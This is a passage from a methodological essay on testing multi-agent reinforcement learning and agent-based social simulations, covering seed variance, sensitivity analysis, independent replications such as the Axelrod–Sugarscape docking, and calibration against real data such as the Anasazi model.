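The methods above mostly serve engineers who want to know which algorithm scores higher. Social scientists more often want to know what kinds of society can result, and how often each one does. If some populations cooperate and others collapse, the finding is the share that collapse, and the average outcome may not match what happened in any of them.

Even on a simple task, the random seed can determine whether a run succeeds. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each run of one program in *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent learning algorithms, either solved the task with a score of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. The program averaged −178.6 over an early set of three seeds, two of which failed, and −144.9 over ten seeds, eight of which succeeded. No run scored near either average,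 so the success rate describes the results better.

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents per Atari game and let each play 100 times. For one algorithm on Q\*bert, the average score was one of the least common, and each trained agent had both good and bad games. In Space Invaders, two clusters of scores appeared only when the researchers pooled different agents. The first pattern is like a society that alternates between good and bad years, and the second is like a set of societies of which some are always good and others always bad. To tell them apart, researchers have to test each trained population many times and also train many populations, because even a thousand test episodes with one population are evidence about only one society. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) similarly separates luck in training, which calls for more seeds, from luck in the choice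 of maps, which calls for more maps, and luck in the test episodes, which calls for more tests.

The interquartile mean, a popular remedy for odd runs, is misleading here because it can hide the collapse of whole populations. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for comparing algorithms. It discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Suppose researchers train 20 populations in an orchard like Harvest. In 16 of them, each agent collects 100 apples. In the other four, the agents strip the trees and collect only 10 each. The plain mean is 82, which describes none of the populations. The interquartile mean is 100, because it drops five runs from each end, including all four collapses.

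*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trims its learning curves in this way at every time step. That is sensible when comparing algorithms, where a few extreme runs are a nuisance. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which would show the four collapses. A paper that addresses a social question should present this plot before any average.

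Researchers also need enough runs to see a collapse. If a fraction p of runs collapse, the chance that n seeds include no collapse is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if 30% of runs collapse, the chance of seeing no collapse in five seeds is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

| Share of runs that collapse | Chance that five seeds miss it | Seeds needed to bring that below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
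| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |

These numbers of runs are enough to reveal a collapse, but estimating how often collapse happens takes more. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds and reports Wilson intervals, a standard measure of uncertainty about a proportion. If none of 50 runs reaches an outcome, its true frequency could still be as high as 7.1%. By the same formula, the rate of collapse could be as high as 28% after ten runs without one and 43% after five, so a report of stable cooperation in five runs does little to rule out collapse.

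### Learning settings as assumptions about people

Engineers choose hyperparameters to make training work. Once each agent stands in for a person, the same numbers also describe how people behave.

| Setting | In the algorithm | If said of people |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | Weight given to later rewards | How patient they are, or how likely they think it is that the game will go on |
| Exploration rate | Share of random moves | How often they act at random, whatever the harm |
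| Learning rate | Share of each error corrected | How far one experience changes their minds |
| Batch size | Experiences averaged before each update | How long they keep a habit before reviewing it |
| Shared weights | One network controls every agent | They all have the same brain, and each learns from what happens to the others |
| Identical settings | Same values for every agent | Nobody is more patient, curious or stubborn than anyone else |

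Some learning settings would be odd descriptions of real people. In the game Gathering, agents still made a tenth of their moves at random at the end of training, and one of their eight actions was to fire, so about one move in 80 was a random shot. Shared weights make a convention such as driving on the left much easier to reach, because all drivers learn the same habit. For agents built on language models, the prompt format is another such setting. If the claim is about a population of AI agents, their developers can look up the real settings.

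These choices would matter little if the results did not depend on them, but cooperation does. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two learners who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and remember only the last round. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. A lone defector earns T, for example 1.5, and the victim earns S, for example −0.2. The one robust way to cooperate is a strategy called Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. A player cooperates if both did the same thing last time and defects if they did different things, so a single slip leads to one round of mutual defection and then back to cooperation. This strategy is stable if the discount factor δ and the exploration rate ε satisfy:

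δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

With the example payoffs and almost no exploration, the discount factor δ must exceed 0.5 for cooperation to be stable. The threshold rises to 0.60 at an exploration rate of 10% and to 0.93 at 30%. Above roughly a third, it exceeds 1, so cooperation is not stable however patient the agents are. Mutual defection is stable at every exploration rate. Results from simulations of pricing algorithms may also depend on the exploration rate.

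Even if a strategy is stable, agents may never learn it. Barfuss and Meylahn first gave the learners perfect information about each other's current behaviour. At best, 40–50% of starting points led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, and this required learning and exploration rates of no more than about 0.1. They then had the agents learn from limited samples of a few thousand rounds, so that chance affected each update. Pairs now cooperated in over 80% of 1,000 runs. They attribute the increase to random fluctuations dislodging pairs from defection more easily than from this form of cooperation. Sampling noise, which few social theories would include among their assumptions, thus roughly doubled the rate of cooperation.

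*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* supports the same conclusion. It finds that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, and that smaller batches help agents escape from defection sooner. It also identifies cooperation that is purely an artefact, in a one-off game between two agents where cooperating costs the player c and gives the other b. Defecting always earns more, but agents that start with high expectations can get stuck cooperating because they try defection too seldom to value it correctly. This can happen when their exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 50% if the benefit is four times the cost.

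The length of training is also a setting that can change the result. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied two agents with no memory of earlier rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one run, the agents were initially willing to cooperate and seemed to settle into lasting cooperation. After about two million steps the cooperation broke down, and both agents eventually entered endless cycles. An agent updates its estimate only for the action it takes, so one that nearly always cooperates very rarely learns what defection would earn. A researcher who stopped after one million steps would have reported stable cooperation. Stopping early can also hide later improvement. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, a researcher who stopped before the 1,500th episode would have reported a ruined commons.

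Goll and colleagues' agents also show that interpreting a learning setting psychologically can mislead. The discount factor can be read as patience, but these agents have no memory, so neither can reward or punish the other later, and patience gives them no reason to act differently. Yet the discount factor changes the outcome. Below about 0.75, the agents settle at a cooperation rate of 23%. At 0.8, they settle there only under the seemingly harmless assumption that they start out exactly alike. The slightest difference between them sends them into cycles. A researcher who attributed the effect of the discount factor to patience would be giving a social explanation for a quirk of the learning rule.

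Failed training can also be mistaken for a social outcome. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that these algorithms can end in poor behaviour without any sign of failure. Henderson and colleagues saw a simulated swimmer curl up and flail even though its learning curve looked successful. When a population collapses, researchers can freeze all the agents but one and retrain that one at length. If it soon finds much better behaviour, the others had probably not finished learning, and the collapse is weak evidence of a social trap.

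### Changing one setting at a time

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when the settings change. It usually starts from a default and varies one setting at a time, as Henderson and colleagues did and as the governance study with five seeds does. This takes little compute, but it misses effects that appear only when several settings change together.

Another condition in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* provides an example. If agents can see each other's reputations with probability q, cooperation with those in good standing is stable when γq > c/b, where γ is the discount factor, c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit. If the benefit is twice the cost, γq must exceed 0.5. When γ and q are both 0.6, their product is 0.36 and cooperation fails. Raising either one alone to 0.8 gives 0.48, which is still too low, so a researcher who varied one at a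 time would conclude that neither patience nor reputation matters. Raising both to 0.8 gives 0.64, and cooperation holds. A researcher who started there and lowered one at a time to 0.6 would conclude that both matter, because either change ends cooperation.

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the settings together over their plausible ranges and divides up the variation in the result. The share due to setting X alone is its first-order Sobol index:

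S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the outcome, and E[Y | X] is its average over all values of the other settings when X is held fixed. In the reputation example, if cooperation scores 1, failure scores 0, and the four combinations are equally likely, each setting accounts for a third of the variation and their interaction accounts for the remaining third. In a simulation with random seeds, some of the variation comes from the seeds, so each combination needs several runs.

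Barfuss and Meylahn came close to this with a grid of ten batch sizes, five learning rates and five exploration rates, with 1,000 runs at each point. Many of the 250 combinations gave high cooperation, which supports their result. Batch size had no consistent effect across the grid, but among the better learning and exploration rates, intermediate batches gave high cooperation quickly. They could do so many runs because their agents are small tables of numbers. Testing five settings with five values each takes 3,125 combinations, or more than 90,000 runs at 29 seeds per combination, which is far too many for populations of neural networks. Researchers can instead sample combinations at random, or run the full analysis on a smaller version of the model.

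The effect of network size can depend on the learning algorithm. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged the network in one algorithm, its average score on HalfCheetah fell from 2,201 to −1,180. The same change raised another algorithm's score from 4,198 to 5,579. They suggest that a larger network may need different settings, such as a different learning rate. Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks made agents in Gathering more aggressive, but researchers should check that this holds across a range of learning rates before treating it as a fact about cognitive capacity.

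### Tuning until something interesting happens

Environments have settings too, such as how fast apples grow back or how long an agent hit by a rival's beam stays out of the game. Researchers often adjust these settings until the agents do something worth reporting, and the published paper may include only the final version. If a striking pattern would appear by luck in 5% of environments, someone who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

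Clary and colleagues explain that if someone scores many candidates and keeps the best, its score will be too high on average, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. *RLDISCOVER* reports that when the winning programs from its search were run again, their scores fell on seven of nine tasks, by up to 0.071. Gorsane and colleagues showed that the choice of test environments can also distort results. In the original data from 14 battle maps in the game StarCraft, an algorithm called QMIX beat one called VDN. By picking six of the maps, a typical number for a paper, Gorsane and colleagues could make the difference disappear and even make VDN seem to learn faster.

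Rerunning the chosen environment with fresh seeds corrects for lucky seeds, but not for how the environment was selected. A pattern may appear with every seed and still occur only within a narrow range of regrowth rates. This doesn't weaken a claim that something can happen, because one genuine case is enough, however long the search took. But a claim that commons usually recover, or that scarcity generally leads to conflict, depends on how the result varies across environments, including those the researchers tried and dropped. To support such a claim, researchers would have to choose the outcome measure and the range of environments before training, then publish the share of that range in which the pattern appears.

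## Does the result survive being rebuilt by someone else?

Rerunning a published simulation with its original seeds confirms little more than that the published results match the program's output. Runs with new seeds still use the same code, so if a mistyped number keeps an agent out of the game for 250 steps instead of 25, it will do so in every run.

Replication is a harder test, because someone writes a new program from the published description. If the results differ, either program may contain a bug, or the description may omit an assumption that matters or not match the model that was run. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, advise writing a first version before contacting the authors or reading their code. People who see the code early tend to copy its choices, and working without it raises questions that show what is missing from the paper.

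A successful rebuild supports verification, since two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. It doesn't replace validation, although rebuilding forces someone to ask again what each rule is supposed to represent.

### Docking two models of culture

In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of one simulation in another built for a different purpose. They called this docking, after the joining of two unlike spacecraft.

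The target was Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Villages fill a square grid, and each has several cultural features, such as a form of dress or a religious practice, whose values start out random. At each step, the program picks a village and one of its neighbours. The more features they share, the likelier they are to interact. If they do, the village copies one of the neighbour's features on which they differ. The run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or has no features in common.

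On a 10 by 10 grid, with five features and 15 possible values for each, Axelrod's runs ended with an average of 20 separate cultural regions, although one might expect a single culture to take over. Larger grids produced more regions up to a point and then, surprisingly, fewer.

The other model was Sugarscape, in which agents roam a landscape in search of sugar and can also trade, fight, reproduce and fall ill. Its authors, Epstein and Axtell, had to make several changes:

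- They stopped the agents from moving and let them see only their four immediate neighbours.
- They put an agent on every square, where Sugarscape normally has empty ones.
- They gave the map real borders. Before, an agent that left on one side reappeared on the other.
- They made the number of features and values adjustable.
- They replaced Sugarscape's rule for spreading culture, which ignored similarity, with Axelrod's.

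Two months later, while preparing to write up the results, Axtell noticed another difference. In Axelrod's model the active village copied a neighbour, but in Sugarscape the active agent made a neighbour copy it. Villages at the edge have fewer neighbours, so this gave them fewer chances to change. Axtell corrected this and produced new data.

The team knew of one remaining difference between the models but left it because it seemed too small to matter. Sugarscape activates agents from a shuffled list, so each acts once per round. Axelrod's program draws a village at random each time, so one village may act twice before another acts at all. The two models matched statistically at 11 of the 12 settings. At the twelfth, a 20 by 20 grid, Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape 9.23. When Axtell switched Sugarscape to random draws, its average rose to 14.8, and all 12 settings matched.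 Axtell and colleagues think that equal turns spread influence more evenly, so that fewer cultures survive.

The work took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours together and let them test Axelrod's assumptions. When they let 100 agents move around, the average number of cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1. When they paired agents at random regardless of location, all ten runs ended with one culture. Lasting diversity in this model requires that agents with nothing in common never influence each other, so anyone applying the model to a society with migration should be wary.

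### How close is close enough?

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards of agreement, and each calls for a different test.

| Standard | What the two models share | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical identity | Exactly the same numbers | Give both programs the same random numbers and compare their output digit by digit |
| Distributional equivalence | The same spread of results over many runs | Choose the important measures and compare their distributions |
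| Relational equivalence | The same relationship between settings and results | Vary a setting in both models and compare the direction or shape of the response |

Numerical identity is rarely a realistic goal for models that involve chance, because separately written programs use their random numbers in different orders. Relational equivalence is the weakest standard but often the relevant one. Even before the final correction, Sugarscape reproduced the surprising relationship in Axelrod's model, with fewer regions on the 20 by 20 grid than on the 10 by 10 grid, although the averages differed. That would be enough to support the claim that diversity can fall as a territory grows, but not to estimate by how much.

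Tests of distributional equivalence contain a trap. To compare results across grid sizes, Axtell and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of runs in each model that end with x regions or fewer, and D is the largest gap between them. With 40 runs of each model, a gap above 0.304 is significant at the 5% level. The gap on the 20 by 20 grid was 0.5, so the test detected the mismatch. With ten runs of each, the threshold would have been about 0.61, and the same gap would not have been significant. Axtell and colleagues point out that this creates a perverse incentive, because the fewer runs researchers make, the easier it is for them to report that two models are equivalent.

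One of their own comparisons illustrates the problem. With five features and ten values for each, Axelrod's model averaged 3.2 regions and Sugarscape's first version averaged 5.3, over ten runs of each. The difference was not statistically significant. But a rough 95% interval for it runs from −0.8 to 5.0, so the data are compatible with both identical averages and a Sugarscape average more than twice Axelrod's.

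To demonstrate equivalence, researchers have to presume that the results differ until the data show otherwise. They state in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Axtell and colleagues suggested a test along these lines for future work.

### When the rebuilt model disagrees

Wilensky and Rand rebuilt a model of ethnocentrism by Axelrod and Ross Hammond. Agents of four colours live on a 50-by-50 grid. Each inherits one rule for treating agents of its own colour and another for treating the rest. Helping a neighbour lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. An ethnocentric agent helps only neighbours of its own colour. In the original program, 76% of agents were ethnocentric by the end, and 74% of decisions were cooperative.

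Wilensky wrote the first rebuild while listening to Axelrod present the model at a conference. When a student of Axelrod's compared the two programs, the rebuild had fewer ethnocentric agents (69%) and more cooperation (80%) than the original, and it took several attempts to find out why.

Rand first suspected that the order of play caused the mismatch, since neighbours chose simultaneously in the rebuild but took turns in the original. That difference could not affect the totals. Rand then found that the student had read the variable "cc-count" as the number of acts of mutual cooperation, when it counted agents who help everyone. Correcting the measurement made the mismatch slightly worse.

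The next difference was the order of events. In the original, newcomers interacted with their neighbours before anyone reproduced. In the rebuild, births came first, so newcomers had no chance to improve their odds of reproducing, and the population was smaller and more erratic. Finally, Hammond noticed that the original shuffled the agents before each round of births, whereas the rebuild kept one order throughout a run, so some agents always got to claim empty squares before others.

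With these differences removed, the share of ethnocentric agents was 74.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the original. Cooperation was 76.8%, still statistically distinguishable from the original 74.2%. The usual test is too strict here. The difference is probably real, but a rough 95% interval for it runs from 0.6 to 4.6 percentage points, so the two programs agree to within five points.

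Wilensky and Rand accepted the match because the original claim was about ethnocentrism. But they had adjusted their program until it agreed with the original, so the match mostly shows what the original program does. The versions that didn't match are better evidence of robustness, because ethnocentric agents were a clear majority in those too.

### A model that could not be recovered

In Joshua Epstein's demographic Prisoner's Dilemma, agents wander around a 30 by 30 grid and play against the neighbours they meet. Each is born a cooperator or a defector and never changes. Agents die if their total payoff falls below zero and have offspring if it grows large enough. Although the agents have no memory and can't recognise defectors, cooperators soon make up nearly 90% of the population.

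Radax and Rengs (2009), in *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, rebuilt Epstein's model from its published description after he did not answer their request for contact. Their first version behaved similarly to the original but failed the statistical tests. They listed seven details that were ambiguous or that they wanted to check. For instance, dead agents might leave the grid at once or at the end of the round, and newborns might start at age one or at a random age. Two options for each detail gave 128 versions of the model. They ran every version 30 times for each of two of Epstein's experiments, 7,680 runs in all.

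In the experiment where agents could not die of old age, only one version matched. In that version, all agents move before any of them play, whereas Epstein's paper specifies that each agent completes its turn before the next one starts. In the experiment with a maximum age, seven versions matched, but all of them used separate turns, so no version matched both experiments.

Radax and Rengs suspect that the two experiments came from slightly different programs. This is plausible, but the 128 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. The correct version would have had to pass four tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, so the procedure could miss it up to a fifth of the time. In a later version of the study, *Prospects and Pitfalls of Statistical Testing* (2010), they stress that the power of such tests depends heavily on the available data.

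Their systematic tests also showed that switching between separate turns and synchronised steps changed the outcome significantly in every comparison, while the choice of random number generator had no effect. Radax and Rengs conclude that cooperation prevails under a wide variety of circumstances, which is true if "prevails" means that cooperators survive. In the experiment with a maximum age, however, synchronised steps combined with immediate removal of the dead left roughly equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Whether cooperators dominate therefore depends on the timing of events.

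### A norm that lasts a hundred generations

In 1986 Axelrod studied how a norm against selfish behaviour could survive when punishing offenders also hurts the punisher. In his model, 20 agents each have a level of boldness and vengefulness. An agent defects if its boldness exceeds the chance of being seen, and it punishes the defections it sees with a probability equal to its vengefulness. A defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. When an agent punishes a defector, the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. The most successful agents leave extra copies in the next generation, with occasional mutations.

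Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who see a defection and don't punish it. The norm held in all five runs of 100 generations.

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for a million generations. After 100 generations, the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but over the longer period it usually collapsed. Once boldness is very low, agents defect only when others are unlikely to see them, so anyone who fails to punish a defection is also unlikely to be caught. Vengefulness can then decline without consequences until a bold mutant appears and takes over.

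Galan and Izquierdo argue that nobody knows how much real time a generation in this model represents, so the objection that no real institution stays fixed for a million generations may not apply. They also found reversals that happen much sooner. In the original model, an agent could gain at most 3 points per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 by failing to punish others. When they divided both the cost and the penalty of metanorm punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. Three other ways of favouring successful agents also gave substantially different results. However, raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost all runs, because more frequent defection exposed more of the agents who failed to punish.

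A second rebuild produced a different result again. In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) found that the norm collapsed in 13% of 1,000 long runs, compared with nearly 70% in Galan and Izquierdo's version. They traced the difference to what happens when all agents have the same score.

Under Axelrod's rule, agents whose score is at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies. If nobody defects, all scores are zero and so is the standard deviation, so every agent qualifies. The program then makes 40 copies and deletes 20 at random. In one example from Mahmoud and colleagues, this random deletion cut average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation. They copied each agent only once in such cases, reasoning that the rule was meant to favour better agents. The change removed most of the random drift and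 with it most of the collapses.

Galan and Izquierdo follow the rule as written, while Mahmoud and colleagues follow what seems to be its purpose. Metanorms can sustain a norm in this model, so Axelrod's claim holds as a claim about what is possible. But whether they usually do so in the long run depends on a tie-breaking rule that has nothing to do with any theory of norms.

### Writing the model down

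Better descriptions would prevent some of these problems. In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues published the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol, a standard outline for describing agent-based models. Modellers first state the model's purpose, its agents and variables, and the order of events. They then explain design concepts, such as how agents sense their surroundings and adapt. Last, they give the starting conditions, the input data and the exact rules for each process.

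The heading for the order of events would have been the place to state when dead agents leave Epstein's grid, but a heading only prompts the author to think about the question. Radax and Rengs found that even pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of a program, can be ambiguous. Authors should therefore also publish their code, so that others can look up what the description omits. For a MARL model, they also need to describe the learning algorithm, the networks, the exact rewards and the length of training.

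### Who has rebuilt the MARL results?

Outside the dispute over pricing algorithms, few MARL findings about social behaviour have faced this kind of scrutiny. Two of the best known concern Harvest and a companion game called Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent earns more by picking apples while others clean.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. In its basic form, agent i then maximises

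uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents. α measures how much an agent dislikes having less than others, and β how much it dislikes having more. In the games, agents compare rewards smoothed over time, since they rarely collect apples at the same moment. Hughes and colleagues found that inequity aversion improved cooperation, and they present the work as helping to explain how groups of people cooperate.

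In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead rewarded agents for influencing each other. An agent estimates how much its action changed another agent's choice, compared with other actions it could have taken, and receives a bonus when the effect is large. They reported that this improved coordination in both games.

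*Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019) is an open-source version of the two games. It lists Leibo and Hughes among those who helped with the reproduction, which makes the games more likely to match the originals but means the rebuild is not independent. The graphs on the project's page can't confirm the original results, because they show agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using untuned settings. Hughes and colleagues used A3C, which the developers say "remains untested" in the new version.

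The closest thing to an outside test is a master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020). Heemskerk, who also contributed to the open-source code, combined a curiosity reward with an empowerment reward, the family that includes social influence. With PPO, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that such rewards significantly changed the outcome in either game, and PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all.

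This doesn't refute Jaques and colleagues, because Heemskerk used a different algorithm, did not tune its settings, and would have needed an equivalence test to conclude that the rewards have no effect. But if influence promotes cooperation only among agents that learn by A3C, anyone who applies the finding to people needs to argue that people learn in a similar way. A good next experiment would be to train both algorithms with equal tuning, with and without the influence reward.

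A search from the open-source code through related theses and later reimplementations found no completed independent reproduction of either finding. The search was limited, so one may exist.

Newer software makes such work much faster. *SocialJax* is a collection of social dilemma games whose training runs at least 50 times faster than the baselines supplied with Melting Pot, an earlier DeepMind test suite. Its developers checked the games with Schelling diagrams, which plot what one agent earns by cooperating or defecting against the number of others who cooperate. These diagrams can confirm that a rebuilt game is still a social dilemma, but reproducing the finding about inequity aversion also requires training agents with and without it and obtaining the reported difference.

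Later variants can share the original's name but differ too much to test its result. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) puts language-model agents into new versions of Cleanup and Harvest. In its orchard, the open-source and GPT models picked the trees bare early in every trial and did not improve with experience. This is evidence about those models, but it doesn't contradict the recovery that Perolat and colleagues observed in Harvest, because both the game and the agents are different. Wu's rebuild of Harvest, in which the orchard never recovered, bears more directly on that result.

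Published reproductions of simulations with language models may be closer to reruns than to independent rebuilds. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. Curvo and colleagues repeated its key experiments in 2025 and confirmed that large models sustained cooperation better than small ones. They also extended the framework to newer models and to instructions in Japanese. These extensions test whether the result depends on one model or one language, but any study that reuses the original code for the lake also repeats any mistakes in it. An exact rerun may also become impossible, because it needs the same version of each language model and companies withdraw old versions.

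## How can a simulated population be checked against real data?

Validating a simulated population requires data from the society it represents. Running the simulation with new seeds or settings, or rebuilding it independently, only compares it with itself or with other simulations. Tesfatsion's *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models* distinguishes four aspects of validation. Modellers can check the model's inputs, such as starting conditions and parameter values from other studies, and its processes, meaning its rules and institutions. They can also check how well its output fits the data they used to build it, and how well it forecasts data they held back or collected later.

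### From expert opinion to prediction

The weakest check is to ask people who know the target system whether the model looks right. They can catch absurd rules, as a fisher would if simulated boats went out in storms. Some teams build this check into their work through participatory modelling, in which researchers and local stakeholders repeat a cycle of field study, role-playing games, model building and simulation experiments. But experts usually know what the model is supposed to produce, and they can be lenient about its rules when the outcome looks familiar.

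A stronger check compares individual agents with individual people. The flu model that Osoba and colleagues adapted for one of their experiments has this kind of support. Its developers surveyed a nationally representative American panel to measure how people's attitude to vaccination changes after they catch flu, get vaccinated or learn of other people's experiences. The model's contact network of about 10,000 people came from data on Portland, Oregon. Such data constrain a rule before anyone runs the simulation, so the modeller has less freedom to adjust it until the simulated epidemic looks right.

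Comparing an aggregate statistic, such as the number of infections or the yearly catch, with real data tests the simulated interactions as well as the simulated individuals. Different models can produce the same aggregate result, a problem called equifinality, so a match is only limited evidence for any one model. Ecologists therefore match several patterns at once, at different levels of the system. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) presented this as a general strategy for designing and testing agent-based models in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*.

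*Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, a study of simulated field voles, gives the example of small mammals whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. Several mechanisms could produce these cycles, so ecologists narrow them down by also looking at how the cycles change with weather, latitude and type of predator, and at how the animals behave when they are crowded or scarce. If a wrong mechanism had a 1-in-5 chance of matching each of four unrelated patterns, it would have a 1-in-625 chance of matching all four.

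*Modelling Skylarks (Alauda arvensis) to Predict Impacts of Changes in Land Management* points out that matching a real pattern is evidence for a model only if the pattern emerges from the agents' interactions. A pattern that the modeller built in will match the data even if the mechanism is wrong. The paper also recommends observing the model the way field workers observe the world. If inspectors count boats only on weekdays, for instance, the simulated count should leave out weekends too.

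The strongest check is to predict data that were not used to fit the model, ideally data that did not yet exist when the prediction was made. Fitted parameters can reflect chance events in the years on record, and those events won't recur. For a claim about an intervention such as a closed fishing season, though, data on how individual fishers respond to it may be more useful than another accurate forecast.

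### Choosing parameters by simulated moments

Calibration means choosing parameter values that bring a model's output close to the data. In the method of simulated moments, the modeller picks some summary statistics, called moments, calculates them from real data, and looks for the parameters θ that minimise the distance

D(θ) = [m_obs − m_sim(θ)]ᵀ W [m_obs − m_sim(θ)]

Here m_obs is the list of observed statistics, and m_sim(θ) is the same list from the simulation, usually averaged over many seeds. The matrix W sets how much each statistic counts. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) fits seven statistics and takes W from the inverse of their estimated covariance matrix. Noisy statistics then count for less, and two statistics that always move together don't count twice. If the statistics are uncorrelated, D is the sum of the squared differences, with each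 difference divided by its standard error before squaring.

Suppose a model of a fishery has two parameters, one for how many fish the boats deliberately leave and one for how readily they chase rivals away. Two parameter sets give these results:

| | Catch per boat (tonnes) | Confrontations per year |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, with standard error | 40 ± 2 | 12 ± 3 |
| Set A: much restraint, little chasing | 41 | 3 |
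| Set B: little restraint, much chasing | 39 | 15 |

Both sets fit the catch equally well, each with a distance of (1/2)² = 0.25. The confrontations add (9/3)² = 9 to set A and (3/3)² = 1 to set B, bringing the totals to 9.25 and 1.25, so set B fits much better overall. But if the record of confrontations were so poor that its standard error was 12, the totals would be 0.81 and 0.31, which are too close to justify choosing either set. Two free parameters can often match two statistics exactly even when the whole model is wrong, so detecting the error would require a third statistic.

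Published targets are sometimes loose. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), which simulates a stock market, reports a yearly volatility of 17–20% against a target of 14–20%. Its daily kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are, is 4.5–8.9 against a target of 4–10. Many parameter settings would meet targets this wide. The paper appropriately describes the exercise as calibration, which yields plausible magnitudes, rather than estimation, which would attach standard errors to them.

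Because of chance and incomplete observation, several parameter sets may fit the same data, so *Large Population Models* (2025) calls for estimates of the uncertainty around calibrated values. Anyone assessing an intervention should simulate it under every set that fits. A ban on chasing rivals away could have very different effects under set A and set B, as with the two orchard societies.

### A valley in Arizona

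The Artificial Anasazi model shows that a simulation can fit real data well and still leave many questions unanswered. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) simulates maize farmers in Long House Valley, a 96-square-kilometre area whose people left around 1300. Each agent is a household of five that needs 800 kg of maize a year and can store two years' supply. If its store and expected harvest won't meet its needs, the household moves to the nearest free plot that could feed it, or leaves the valley if there is none. Grown daughters start new households. The model includes a reconstructed harvest for every hectare in every year.

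An earlier version of the model produced far too many households, and every attempt to reduce them by changing the agents' parameters made the population collapse too early. Axtell and colleagues then let households differ in when they stop having children, when they die and how often they split. They adjusted eight parameters, the upper and lower limits for each of these three traits plus the average harvest and its variance, to bring the simulated number of households as close as possible to the archaeological estimate across all years. The best settings cut harvests to about 60% of the original level and raised their variance from 0.1 to 0.4.

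The fitted model follows the rise and fall of the population well. It has too few people in the first 200 years and somewhat too many at the peak just after 1100. It also reproduces the clustering of settlements along the boundaries between land zones and a gradual move north. But in the simulation, a reduced population could have stayed in the north of the valley after 1300, whereas the real valley emptied.

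Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. The population curve is weak evidence because the researchers chose the parameters to fit it. They did not fit the settlement maps, so the maps are in principle a better test. However, the rules require a household to live within a kilometre of its field and in a less productive zone than the field, and these requirements alone make settlements likely to line up along zone boundaries. The move north is more informative because no rule directs households north, although the reconstructed harvests draw them to the better land there.

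The historical record is also partly an estimate. Axtell and colleagues count five surface rooms, or one pithouse, as one household. If families typically used four rooms, the true number of households in the surface dwellings was a quarter higher than this estimate.

The simulation did not empty the valley, and this may be its most useful result. Axtell and colleagues infer that poor harvests alone did not drive everyone out and that people also had social reasons for leaving. They also mention disease and the possibility that too few people remained to maintain their institutions. The inference depends on the fitted harvest level, but it shows how a mismatch with the historical record can be informative when a simulation's inputs come from independent data.

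In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model and compared it with a much simpler one that had no agents. The simpler model assumes that each year's population equals the valley's carrying capacity, which is the number of plots that could feed a household. Janssen found that the fit depends mainly on the two harvest parameters, which determine the carrying capacity, and that the agents' behaviour improves the fit only modestly. The best-fitting harvest level is 0.56 with agents and 0.54 or 0.56 without them, depending on the measure of error. The fit is therefore evidence that food limited the population, but it is weak evidence about how households made decisions.

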